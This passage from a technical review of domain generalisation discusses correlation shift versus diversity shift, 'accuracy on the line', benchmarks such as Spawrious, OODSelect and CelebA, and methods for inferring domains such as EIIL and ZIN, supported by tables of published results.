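| DANN | −2 | −3 | 24.5% | 86.0% | 69.4% |

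No method beat ERM under both diversity shift and correlation shift. Across all 16 methods, the correlation between a method's points under the two shifts is only −0.08, so its rank under diversity shift gives almost no information about its rank under correlation shift.

The scores are also fragile. MMD gets +2 for diversity shift, yet its average accuracy on those four datasets is 69.7%, below ERM's 70.5%, because it loses four percentage points on Terra Incognita. VREx and group DRO get their +1 entirely from the coloured digits. On CelebA, no method beat ERM by more than 0.3 percentage points.

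Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) state in *Rethinking GA2Ms* that they study only diversity shift. They cut connected regions out of 40 tabular datasets, trained models on the remaining data and tested them on the missing regions. Their model, a sum of smooth curves, lost less accuracy than a standard one built from decision trees. The result doesn't show how either model would perform if the columns' correlations changed.

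### Whole images instead of features

*NICO++* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2022) divides shifts differently, into covariate shift (a change in which images occur) and concept shift (a change in the label a given image receives). This division doesn't require deciding which features determine the class.

Covariate shift here is the most that the disagreement between two predictors can change from one domain to the other. If the predictors can be any functions and each error counts as 1, this equals ½ ∫ |p(x) − q(x)| dx, where x is the whole image. Concept shift is the error from using one domain's labelling rule in the other. It has two versions, one for the easier direction and one for the harder.

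If the faces show smiles clearly, a smiling woman has the same label at every correlation, so the concept shift is zero. The covariate shift between c and c′ is |c − c′|/2. *OoD-Bench* counts this change as correlation shift, but by these measures it is entirely covariate shift, as is the change from photographs to sketches in PACS. PACS and the reversed faces therefore differ only in the amount of covariate shift, which makes the measures less useful for finding benchmarks that test separation.

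Zhang, He and colleagues prove error bounds and conclude from them that a good benchmark has a large covariate shift and little concept shift. They reason that no model can learn a rule that changes in the test domain. For example, if circles belong to class A in training and class B in the test, a model cannot learn about the change from the training data.

The argument is an objection to Coloured MNIST, where a quarter of the labels are random, but not to tests on changed correlations where the image shows its class clearly. For example, a Coloured MNIST digit might be shaped like a 3 but have the colour that usually goes with large digits in the training data. In that data, colour predicts the label correctly 85% of the time and shape 75%, so the best guess is "large". In the test data, colour is right only 10% of the time, so the best guess for the same picture is "small".

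Their own dataset has more than 200,000 photographs of 80 categories, each shown in the same ten kinds of setting. This lets an experimenter test one model on several unseen settings and control the strength of the shift.

### Accuracy on the line

We can look for harmful correlations without measuring any features by comparing many models' accuracy on the training distribution with their accuracy on shifted data. If models that rely on a misleading cue do better on the training distribution and worse on shifted data, the two accuracies should move in opposite directions across models. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller and colleagues, 2021) found instead that models that did better on the training distribution also did better on shifted data, across variants of ImageNet and CIFAR-10 (a collection of small pictures), satellite images, wildlife photographs and a synthetic task.

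The relationship is close to a straight line after a transformation that stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. Let Φ⁻¹ be the inverse of the normal distribution function, which turns 50% into 0, 84% into 1 and 97.7% into 2. Accuracy on the line means that, for some slope a and a small ε,

|Φ⁻¹(accuracy on the training distribution) − a · Φ⁻¹(accuracy on shifted data)| ≤ ε

for every model, with a positive. Many researchers took this as a sign that harmful spurious correlations are rare in practice.

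The group accuracies for the faces show why that doesn't follow. Suppose one model uses sex more than another, which gains it one point on the groups that were common in training and costs it some points on the rare ones. At a test correlation c′, it becomes the less accurate model only if the cost is greater than

(1 + c′)/(1 − c′) points.

This is 3 points at c′ = 0.5, 1 point at zero and about 0.1 points at −0.8. A mild shift therefore produces an inverse pattern only if the loss of accuracy on the rare groups is large. Models also differ in how well they recognise faces in general, which raises or lowers both accuracies together. If these differences are large enough, the line can slope upwards even if every model relies on sex.

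### Inverse patterns on real data

Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, looked for exceptions on Camelyon17, where the task is to detect tumours in tissue images from a hospital not in the training data. They took ten networks that differed only in their random starting values, froze everything except the last layer, and retrained that layer. Ten retrainings per network, with training lengths from one to ten passes over the data, gave 1,000 classifiers.

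They also trained 24,000 more classifiers with an added penalty for pairs whose outputs respond in the same way to small changes in the features. These classifiers covered a much wider range of accuracies. For some networks, accuracy at the new hospital rose with accuracy on the training distribution up to a point and then fell, so choosing the classifier with the best training-distribution accuracy meant choosing a worse one for the new hospital.

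Earlier studies had mostly compared different architectures after a fixed amount of training. When Teney, Lin and colleagues did the same, keeping only the classifiers trained for ten passes and plotting all ten networks together, the inverse pattern disappeared. Overall accuracy at the new hospital varied so much between networks that it hid the trend within each one.

They tested five more datasets and found inverse patterns on four. One of these is a set of research abstracts to be sorted into 172 categories, with training and test texts from different years. Another is Waterbirds, but there they plotted worst-group accuracy, which is more likely than average accuracy to show an inverse pattern.

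The encoder was frozen on Camelyon17, so the inverse pattern comes from the readout. The pattern shows that some features help at the training hospitals and mislead at the new one, but not that the encoder mixed them with the signs of a tumour. *OoD-Bench* estimated a correlation shift of zero for this dataset, which is compatible with this result. If a network can recognise the hospital from the look of the slide, the training and test images share almost no features, and the correlation shift has to be close to zero. In that case, the measure misses the reliance on misleading features that a correlation-shift test is meant to find.

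### When a shift can reveal reliance

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal that a model relies on spurious features. They show that accuracy on the line disappears when these conditions hold. A benchmark with accuracy on the line therefore doesn't test for such reliance, and they call it misspecified. Most of the leading datasets they examined show accuracy on the line.

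Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) illustrates the danger with an earlier study of collapsed lungs. Many X-rays that showed the condition also showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. A model that relies on the tube would miss untreated patients, and testing it mostly on patients with tubes wouldn't reveal this.

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues recommend benchmarks without accuracy on the line. This is a reasonable first filter, but a benchmark can lack the line and still be unsuitable. Teney, Lin and colleagues describe shifts so severe that no model does well on the new data, whatever its accuracy on the training distribution. A benchmark with such a shift has no line, but researchers still can't use it to tell which models rely on a misleading cue. Whether the line appears also depends on which models the researchers compare,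 as the Camelyon17 results show.

*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025) examines why models that use every available feature often beat models restricted to the causes of the outcome, even on new domains. In its simulation, where only one feature is causal, a regression on all the features did better when the relationships stayed the same in the test data, but a regression on the causal feature alone did better when the non-causal features' relationship to the outcome changed sign. The original finding came from a 2024 study by Nastl and Hardt, whose datasets contain very little change of this kind.

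### Averages can hide the pattern

A benchmark may show accuracy on the line overall and still contain many images for which the pattern is reversed. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, developed a method called OODSelect to find them. They train hundreds or thousands of models and record which test images each one gets right. OODSelect then gives every image a weight s between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights to minimise

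corr(accuracy on the training distribution, accuracy on the selected images) + λ(S − Σs)²,

where S is the number of images to select and λ controls how strictly the method keeps to it. They choose the images with one set of models and check the result on another.

The table gives the largest subset they found for each dataset in which the correlation was −0.3 or lower.

| Dataset | Shifted test examples | Largest subset with an inverse pattern | Share |
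|---|---|---|---|
| PACS (sketches) | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |
| Terra Incognita | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| VLCS | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| CivilComments | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |

Only for the chest X-rays does the subset make up more than half of the test set. There the correlation was 0.86 over all the images and −0.60 over the subset. These can both hold only if accuracy on the other 16,433 images varies much more between models than accuracy on the subset does. A model that loses one point on the subset has to gain more than 3.3 points on the rest for its overall accuracy to rise.

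Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation, so small samples don't explain the result. The images that the most models got wrong had a correlation near zero, and Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues conclude that OODSelect isn't just finding difficult or mislabelled images. This check is less convincing for mislabelled images, because a better model is more likely to contradict a wrong label, which produces an inverse correlation. Wrong labels could hardly account for 55,000 X-rays, but they might account for much of a subset of 250 sketches.

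The subsets also don't identify the cue the models use. In the X-rays, pleural conditions (which affect the lining of the lungs) were more common in the subset (68%) than in the full test set (61%). This indicates only which patients do worse as models improve. A test with labelled factors gives a clearer answer because the experimenter knows which factor changed, and it leaves less freedom to search for subsets.

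### Standing in for tests of causal representations

Some researchers want representations that capture the variables that cause an outcome, partly because such representations should keep working when other things change. Researchers usually can't observe those variables directly in photographs, so accuracy on a domain generalisation benchmark would be a convenient substitute test.

*On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (Salaudeen and colleagues, 2024), a workshop paper, gives a condition under which these datasets are reliable proxies. The non-causal features' correlations with the label must be reversed in the test data, or those features must become sufficiently noisy predictors of the label. Benchmarks with such a reversal don't show strong "accuracy on the line", the linear correlation between models' in-distribution and out-of-distribution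 accuracy.

In the linear example, too, the separated predictor does better once c′ falls below 0.61, so the correlation can weaken enough without reversing. But even with a suitable shift, the benchmark tests the whole classifier, so a low score may still be due to the readout rather than the representation.

### A benchmark built around reversed backgrounds

*Spawrious* (Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark in which the correlation is deliberate. It has about 152,000 pictures of four dog breeds on six backgrounds. An image generator produced each picture from a description, such as a brown bulldog running in a jungle on a foggy day, and a captioning model helped to filter out pictures with no dog.

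There are two designs, each with easy, medium and hard versions. In the one-to-one design, each breed has its own background in 97% of the images in one training domain and 87% in the other. The remaining images share a common background, such as a beach. In the easy version's test set, each breed appears on a background that belonged to another breed in training. A classifier that relied only on the background would correctly classify at least 92% of the training images and none of the test images.

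In the many-to-many design, bulldogs and dachshunds share two backgrounds in training, labradors and corgis share two others, and the pairs swap backgrounds in the test. The background narrows the four breeds to two but never identifies the breed. The *OoD-Bench* formula gives a correlation shift of 0.96 for the easy one-to-one version and 1, the maximum, for the many-to-many design.

These accuracies are for ResNet18, a small network, pretrained on ImageNet. CORAL and MMD both make the domains' representations alike, and MMD-AAE is a variant of MMD.

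| Method | One-to-one, easy | One-to-one, hard | Many-to-many, easy | Many-to-many, hard | Average of all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 72% | 66% | 73% | 47% | 63% |
| IRM | 71% | 64% | 73% | 45% | 61% |
| Group DRO | 69% | 61% | 75% | 53% | 64% |
| CORAL | 84% | 72% | 80% | 57% | 71% |
| MMD-AAE | 83% | 73% | 83% | 58% | 72% |

The methods that align the domains did best, although MMD and CORAL both scored below ERM on the correlation-shift part of *OoD-Bench*. A method's rank may therefore differ even between two benchmarks with a large correlation shift. ERM did poorly partly because Lynch and colleagues used its accuracy to decide which combinations of breeds and backgrounds counted as hard.

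The combinations in the *Spawrious* test never occur in training, whereas the training faces include some non-smiling men and smiling women. A model that fails on *Spawrious* may have relied on the background, or it may have trouble with any dog in an unfamiliar place. These results also don't include a test set with the training correlation, so we can't tell from them how much accuracy a method lost under the original correlation to do well under the reversal.

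Lynch and colleagues list NICO among the benchmarks without explicit spurious correlations, although Ye, Li and colleagues use it to test for them. Both are right, because the original collection only labels the settings, and Ye, Li and colleagues created the correlation by choosing which photographs to train on. Many datasets with labelled settings could be turned into correlation-shift tests in the same way.

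### Pretrained models

Pretraining has helped a great deal with diversity shift. For example, CLIP has high accuracy on PACS, though probably in part because its pretraining data included many drawings.

The evidence on correlation shift is less encouraging. In *Spawrious*, no method exceeded 70% accuracy on the hardest version with ResNet50, a larger network also pretrained on ImageNet. Larger architectures sometimes helped, but not consistently across methods. Teney, Lin and colleagues found inverse patterns on Waterbirds with a network pretrained on ImageNet, whether they trained only a linear classifier on its features or the whole network. The OODSelect models include vision transformers and, for text, BERT and GPT-2, so inverse subsets aren't limited to small networks trained from scratch.

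This difference makes sense because pretraining adds images but doesn't change the correlation in the labelled data used to train the readout. Better features can still help by reducing noise, which makes the misleading factor less useful to the readout.

The networks in these experiments are small by 2026 standards. A much larger network might recognise a corgi so reliably that the background adds no useful information. It would then do well on *Spawrious* whether or not it represented dogs and backgrounds separately.

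## What a single source domain cannot reveal

Funke and colleagues say their test differs from most work on domain adaptation and domain generalisation in assuming only one source domain. A single set of photographs can show how strongly smiling and sex are correlated in that set, but not whether the correlation is as strong elsewhere. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) is a method for finding correlations that stay the same across domains, so it needs more than one source domain.

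### Two explanations for the same data

Collecting more images from the same source doesn't solve the problem. *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) proves this and illustrates it with an example based on coloured digits. Each image has a shape, a colour and a label, each with two possible values. The dataset mixes two domains in equal parts, and nobody recorded which image came from which. In the mixture, shape matches the label in 75% of the images and colour matches it in 85%.

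One explanation is that shape is the stable feature. It matches the label 75% of the time in both domains, while colour matches it 80% of the time in one and 90% in the other. But colour could equally be the stable feature, matching the label 85% of the time in both domains, while shape matches it 80% of the time in one and 70% in the other.

| Features that match the label | Shape stable, domain 1 | Shape stable, domain 2 | Colour stable, domain 1 | Colour stable, domain 2 | Mixture, either way |
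|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 60% | 67.5% | 68% | 59.5% | 63.75% |
| Shape only | 15% | 7.5% | 12% | 10.5% | 11.25% |
| Colour only | 20% | 22.5% | 17% | 25.5% | 21.25% |
| Neither | 5% | 2.5% | 3% | 4.5% | 3.75% |

The two mixtures are identical, so no algorithm can determine from the mixture alone which explanation is right, however many images it has. If the images had domain labels, the separate columns would show which explanation is right.

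The theorem extends this to any data in which a spurious feature is related to the label. There is always another process that produces exactly the same data and in which that feature is one of the stable ones. The proof relies on the fact that a joint probability can be factored in any order:

p(shape, colour, label) = p(colour) · p(label | colour) · p(shape | label, colour).

We can generate the images from the right-hand side by drawing a colour, then a label according to its probability given that colour, then a shape according to its probability given both. The images have the same distribution as before, but now the label depends directly on colour. Lin and colleagues define the stable features as the direct causes of the label, so colour is now the stable feature.

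Someone who knows that the labels describe digits can reject the second explanation. The theorem implies only that this knowledge has to come from outside the images and labels.

### Swapping shape and colour

Lin and colleagues then trained networks on both versions of the example, using the usual Coloured MNIST, where shape is stable, and a new dataset called MCOLOR, where colour is stable. In both test sets, the unstable feature matched the label only 10% of the time. A model that uses only shape should therefore be right 75% of the time on Coloured MNIST and 10% on MCOLOR, while a model that uses only colour should be right 10% of the time on Coloured MNIST and 85% on MCOLOR.

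Two of the methods tested try to work without domain labels. Environment inference for invariant learning (EIIL) infers the domains, and learning from failure (LfF) focuses on examples that a first, biased model gets wrong.

| Method | Uses domain labels | Test accuracy, shape stable | Test accuracy, colour stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training (ERM) | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| LfF | No | 21.2% | 74.2% |
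| EIIL | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |
| ERM given only the stable feature | No | 72.1% | 85.0% |

ERM and LfF relied mainly on colour both times, and EIIL relied on shape both times. Only IRM switched to the right feature, because only IRM had the domain labels. A researcher who tested EIIL on Coloured MNIST alone would have thought that EIIL didn't need domain labels.

### What the experimenter has to decide

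The correlation-shift test also works without domain labels, but it needs labels for both factors, and the experimenter must decide that the model should ignore the correlation between them. The factor labels let the experimenter build test sets with different values of c′, but they don't show whether the correlation would change in a new population.

If the experimenter is wrong about which feature is misleading, the test gives the wrong result. On MCOLOR, a model that uses only colour is right 85% of the time in every domain. If an experimenter assumed that colour was the misleading feature and built a test set in which it matched the label only 15% of the time, the model's accuracy would fall to 15%. The model would look badly flawed, although no real domain resembles that test set.

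In the foot-length example, the predictor that also uses height explains one percentage point more of the variance as long as the correlation c′ stays at 0.8. Its error changes linearly with c′, so the choice between the two predictors depends only on the expected average of c′. If the correlation will either stay at 0.8 or disappear, the predictor that uses height is the better choice when the chance of the correlation staying is above 76%. If the alternative is a reversal to −0.8, that chance has to be above 88%. Nothing in the training data helps to estimate these chances.

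Funke and colleagues sensibly chose factors that don't cause each other, but that doesn't guarantee that the factors' correlation will change. A common cause can keep two factors correlated in almost every population, as growth does for foot length and height.

Sometimes a model should ignore a correlation even if it is certain to last. Funke and colleagues give the example of applications where a person's race or gender should not affect the result. A lender may have to ignore a correlation with either, and testing accuracy under correlation shift is then appropriate whether or not the correlation changes.

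### Validation data can favour the wrong model

Funke and colleagues chose the learning rates for the faces by accuracy on validation images that had the same correlation as the training images. Models that use the correlation do better on such images. By that measure, training with the supervised loss alone looks better than adding the CMI penalty, although it makes more errors at c′ = 0. The same bias applies within each method, because settings that weaken the CMI penalty may raise validation accuracy. The published results might therefore understate the penalty's benefit.

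The choice of patients used to select models can affect performance in a new region more than the choice of training method. Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings*, predicted deaths in hospital from intensive-care records. In one experiment they added a false cue, a copy of the outcome that was wrong for 0%, 10% and 20% of the patients in the three training regions and for 90% in the test region. ERM had an AUROC of 30.5% in the test region when they selected models on held-out patients from the training regions, and the best of seven specialised methods had 40.0%. ERM reached 67.8% when they instead selected models on patients for whom the cue was wrong half the time and so carried no information.

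The remedy for the faces is to measure validation accuracy in each of the four groups and weight the groups equally. This estimates accuracy at c′ = 0 without new images, but it requires knowing which correlation will change. Papers should state this and apply the same selection rule to every method.

### Few examples of the rare combinations, or none

At a training correlation of 0.8, each rare group has 513 of the 10,260 faces, and at 0.95 it would have about 128. A model may do badly on these faces because it relies on the correlation, or because it was trained on so few of them.

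A second reference model can help to tell these apart. It would train on 513 images from each of the four groups, so its training set would have as many non-smiling men as that of the model trained at c = 0.8, but no correlation. If it does equally badly on non-smiling men, the shortage of examples is probably the cause. This control isn't perfect, because the model also trains on fewer faces overall.

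Another solution is to compose the images, as Funke and colleagues did for the digit task by making new pairs throughout training. This gave them far more examples than a fixed dataset could, and they never ran out of rare pairs, although they still had a limited number of different 3s and 8s.

Rare groups can also be missing from individual training batches. Funke and colleagues used batches of 100 images. At a correlation of 0.8, fewer than 1% of such batches would lack non-smiling men, compared with about 61% at 0.98. In those batches, the CMI penalty cannot detect that the smile subspace holds the sex of non-smiling people. Larger batches reduce the problem.

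At c = 1 the rare groups are empty. Every man smiles and no woman does, so the two labels are identical and we can't tell from the data which one a subspace represents. A smile subspace that encodes only sex would predict every label correctly. It would also give no information about sex beyond what the smile label implies, so a CMI penalty would be zero.

When some combinations of sex and smiling are missing from the training data, a drop in accuracy may mean only that the test images were unfamiliar. Under the formula of Ye, Li and colleagues, the shift is still a correlation shift if sex is the only other feature, because men and women appear in both datasets. But the test faces will also have features that never occurred in training, such as a beard around an unsmiling mouth, which makes the shift partly a diversity shift. The experimenter should keep at least some examples of every combination,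 or create them by editing images. If neither is possible, the experimenter should label the result separately as a test on unseen combinations.

### Real populations change in several ways at once

Resampling one dataset changes the correlation but not the images within each group. This makes the test easy to interpret but a poor predictor of performance on other datasets. *SleepBand* (2026), a study of models that identify sleep stages from overnight recordings, points out that datasets differ in their patients, recording devices and the habits of the experts who labelled them.

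With a second dataset labelled for the same two factors, an experimenter can estimate how much of the drop in accuracy comes from the change in the mix of groups. The experimenter uses the group accuracies from the original dataset to calculate the expected accuracy for the new dataset's mix, then compares this with the actual accuracy. Suppose a face model has an error rate of 8% on the original dataset, and its expected error rate for the new mix is 23%, but its actual error rate on the new dataset is 30%. The change in the mix then accounts for 15 points of the increase, and other differences between the datasets account for the remaining 7.

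### Inferring the missing domains

Funke and colleagues suggest that methods for discovering domains might be useful in combination with theirs. The method they cite is EIIL, which Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2021), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, proposed for data without domain labels. It has three steps:

1. Train a reference model in the ordinary way.
2. Keep that model fixed and divide the training examples into two groups so that its predictions violate IRM's condition as much as possible.
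3. Treat the two groups as domains and train a new model with IRM or a similar method.

In the second step, each example i has a probability qᵢ(e) of belonging to domain e. The error in that domain is

R̃ᵉ = (1/N) Σᵢ qᵢ(e) · loss(i),

and the algorithm adjusts the probabilities to make the IRM penalty, which depends on the slope of this error, as large as possible.

Suppose the reference model for the coloured digits uses only colour. Creager and colleagues prove that the most extreme division then puts the digits whose colour matches the label in one group and the rest in the other. To fit the labels, the model would need to be more confident in the first group and reverse its predictions in the second, so no single readout of colour suits both. Shape matches the label about 75% of the time in each group, so IRM selects shape.

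This contrast is much stronger than in the original domains, where colour matches the label 80% of the time in one and 90% in the other. That may explain why EIIL's test accuracy was slightly higher than that of IRM with the real domain labels (68.4% against 65.5%). On other data, Creager and colleagues combined the inferred domains with group DRO, which minimises the loss on the worst group.

| Dataset | ERM, worst group | Inferred domains, worst group | True groups, worst group |
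|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60.3% | 78.7% | 84.6% |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 61.6% | 67.0% | 69.8% |

The method works only if the reference model relies on the misleading feature. If it relied on shape instead, the same procedure would separate the digits whose shape matches the label from those whose shape doesn't, so shape would look completely unstable and colour would look stable. The reference model therefore determines which feature looks unreliable. This explains the 17.8% on MCOLOR, where ERM mainly used colour, the right feature.

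Creager and colleagues found the same weakness on Coloured MNIST by changing the share of wrong labels. With more than 20% wrong labels, EIIL did at least as well as IRM. Between 10% and 20%, it did worse than IRM but better than ERM. Below 10%, shape predicts the label better than colour does, so ERM learns shape and does well, while EIIL fails.

On Waterbirds, reference models worked better when Creager and colleagues stopped training them early. They suspect that networks learn easy features, such as the background, first. This is plausible, but it makes the method depend on an assumption about which features are easy to learn. They suggest choosing a reference model using validation data with a shift like the one expected later. For CivilComments, they tuned every method on the accuracy of the worst validation group, which required some group labels.

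### When dates and places are enough

Lin and colleagues propose inferring the domains from side information instead, such as the date or place of a photograph. Their method, ZIN, assigns each example to a domain using only this information Z. A readout ω works from the representation Φ in all K inferred domains, and another readout ωₖ is trained for domain k alone. The objective is

R(ω, Φ) + λ Σₖ [ Rₖ(ω, Φ) − Rₖ(ωₖ, Φ) ],

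where R is the overall error and Rₖ is the contribution of domain k. The bracket measures how much better a specialised readout would do. The algorithm searches for the division into domains that makes this penalty largest, while training Φ and ω to make the whole objective small.

Under some further assumptions, Lin and colleagues prove that this finds the stable features if Z meets two conditions, and that it can fail if either is broken. In terms of the remaining uncertainty H about the label Y, they are:

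- For the stable features v, H(Y | v, domain) = H(Y | v) however the method uses Z to form domains. Knowing the date, for example, must not help to predict the label once the stable features are known.
- For each spurious feature s, some way of forming domains from Z makes H(Y | s, domain) clearly smaller than H(Y | s). The feature's relationship with the label must vary with Z, since otherwise nothing distinguishes it from a stable feature.

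The first condition rules out side information that is a cause or effect of the label. It also rules out EIIL's approach of assigning each example separately, because the assignment can depend on the label.

In one simulation, a spurious feature matched the label in 99.9% of examples from the first half of a period and 70% of those from the second half. ZIN used the time of each example and achieved 85.4% accuracy in the worst test domain. IRM achieved 85.5% with the true domains, while ERM achieved 57.3% and EIIL 16.8%.

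Lin and colleagues also tested ZIN on CelebA, with smiling as the label and sex as the misleading factor. ZIN had no labels for sex but could use other attributes, including age, hair colour and glasses.

| Method | Mean test accuracy | Worst test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 70.8% | 47.6% |
| EIIL | 71.5% | 50.5% |
| ZIN, one attribute | 70.8% | 47.6% |
| ZIN, four attributes | 75.2% | 63.5% |
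| ZIN, seven attributes | 76.3% | 67.3% |
| IRM, domains based on sex | 78.4% | 75.0% |

Using a single attribute made no difference, and using seven helped less than using labels for sex. The seven include high cheekbones, which probably breaks the first condition because smiling raises the cheeks. The good result suggests the method can tolerate some violations, but nobody can verify the condition from the data without already knowing the stable features.

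In an experiment on identifying land cover from satellite data, with Africa as the test region, ZIN's accuracy depended on the choice of side information. It was right 62.5% of the time with climate data and 66.1% with latitude and longitude, compared with 58.3% for ERM. Lin and colleagues say climate data worked less well than location because climate itself helps to predict what grows on the land.

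### Several domains may still be too similar

Domain labels help only if the misleading correlation differs between domains. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, measure this difference with γ, which is based on how far the average values of the spurious features differ between domains when the stable features are the same. With a single domain, γ is always zero. They prove for a linear model that if the spurious features depend on the label in the same way in every domain, no amount of data can identify the stable features.

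When the domains do differ, the number of examples needed from each is proportional to

k(d − k) / (|E| γ²),

where d is the number of inputs, k is the number of stable directions among them and |E| is the number of domains. Halving the difference between the domains therefore quadruples the number of examples needed, while halving the number of domains only doubles it. Two very different hospitals can be more informative than many similar ones.

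The formula also assumes that the domains differ in every spurious direction. This generally takes at least d − k + 1 domains, or 17 if there are d = 20 inputs and k = 4 of them are stable. Fewer can be enough if the data have a simpler structure. In simulations with the same numbers of inputs but only four domains, Zhou and colleagues identified 20% of the stable inputs at γ = 0.1, no better than guessing, and all of them at γ = 0.6.

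Their results on photographs are less convincing. On Waterbirds, IRM's worst-group accuracy rose from 74% with "low diversity" to 86% with "high diversity", but ERM's rose more, from 68% to 84%. The low-diversity domains shared a strong bias and the high-diversity ones shared none, so much of the improvement probably came from a weaker correlation in the training data.

Other recent work confirms that data from a few domains may not determine which features are stable. *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (2025) gives examples in which two sets of features are stable across two domains, but only one remains stable when a third domain is added. *Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression* (2026) adds the requirement that spurious features not exactly compensate for a missing stable one.

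Stable features also aren't necessarily causes. *What Environment Invariance Identifies* (2026) shows that the set of an outcome's direct causes remains stable when other features are added, as long as none of them is an effect of the outcome. The direct causes are the smallest stable set, but only if the domains meet two further conditions.

### Several hospitals, but little gain

In their clinical study, Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues trained chest X-ray models on two American collections, used a third to select models in some runs, and tested on PadChest, the only collection from outside the United States. ERM detected pneumonia with an AUROC of 71.8%, and the best specialised method, CORAL, reached 75.6%. ERM's results varied by about five points between runs, so CORAL's lead could be chance. A model trained on PadChest itself reached 84.1%. ERM did better than all seven specialised methods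 at predicting eight diagnoses at once.

Specialised methods gained more when the researchers added an extreme false cue, but they remained far below a model trained without the cue. In the intensive-care experiment with the copied outcome, the best specialised method reached 73.3%, even with the more favourable model selection method, compared with 87.1% for ERM without the cue. With another false cue, making the training regions more different raised AUROC from 38.8% to 55.6% for ERM and from 44.0% to 65.5% for the best method, as the theory would suggest.

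They also resampled the patients so that the link between sex and death differed between regions, which is close to the test that Funke and colleagues propose. No specialised method was consistently better than ERM, and none was both fairer and more accurate. Giving ERM the patient's sex as an input lowered its AUROC from 76.6% to 65.2%, because it made the misleading factor easier to use.

All eight methods used training data from the same hospitals. The study therefore shows that comparing the hospitals during training helped little, but not how much worse a model trained on data from a single hospital would have done.

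### Creating new domains from one

Single-source domain generalisation methods start from one labelled domain and try to compensate for the lack of others. In *Bi-Level Optimization for Single Domain Generalization*, Heidari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) divide these methods into three families. Some apply ordinary image changes such as cropping and mixing, some search for changes that make the images harder for the model, and some use a generative model to create new images. The method in *Adversarial Domain Prompt Tuning and Generation for Single Domain Generalization* (2026), for example, generates images in various styles.

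Heidari and colleagues create five artificial domains by changing the colours, geometry, image quality, texture or scale of the original images. A second network learns to summarise the style of each domain, and the classifier uses this summary to adjust its features. Trained on 10,000 MNIST digits, their model averaged 82.7% accuracy on four other collections of digits, compared with 49.3% for ERM. Trained on the photographs in PACS, it averaged 65.3% on the other three styles. The best earlier method scored 64.1%, and this 1.2-point lead is small compared with the variation between runs.

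They describe a "lottery dilemma", in which a model does well on a target that happens to resemble the altered training images and badly on others. Their own method has the same problem on DomainNet, a collection with 345 classes, where it was right 43.5% of the time on clip art but only 7.1% on quick drawings.

Changing the rule that updates a network's weights can also help. *One-Step Generalization Ratio Guided Optimization for Domain Generalization* (2026) introduces one such rule, GENIE. Networks trained with GENIE on one source domain at a time averaged 58.5% accuracy over four benchmarks, compared with 51.2% for the widely used Adam rule. On PACS, Adam reached 64.3%, compared with the 85.7% that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz reported for ERM with three source styles. Having fewer styles may not explain the whole gap, because one style also supplies fewer images than three and the experiments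 may differ in other ways.

These methods mainly address diversity shift. Blurring or rotating the faces in CelebA produces unfamiliar images, but most of the men in them still smile. Every artificial domain has the same correlation between smiling and sex, so comparing the domains cannot show whether that correlation is stable.

Changing colours is different because it can break the link between colour and label. That would help on Coloured MNIST but do harm on MCOLOR, where colour is the stable feature. Heidari and colleagues call their changes "label-preserving", but here too the experimenter has to know whether a change preserves the label.

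For a pretrained model, "single source" usually describes only the labelled training examples. *Reasoning-Driven Multimodal LLM for Domain Generalization* (2026) uses written chains of reasoning to train a model that handles both images and text, with one Office-Home style as the source each time. Its results suggest that this reasoning transfers to the other styles. But models of this kind have usually already learned from huge collections of images and text. What they learned about objects there may help determine whether they rely on shape or colour, and a benchmark score can't separate that effect from the effect of the reasoning.
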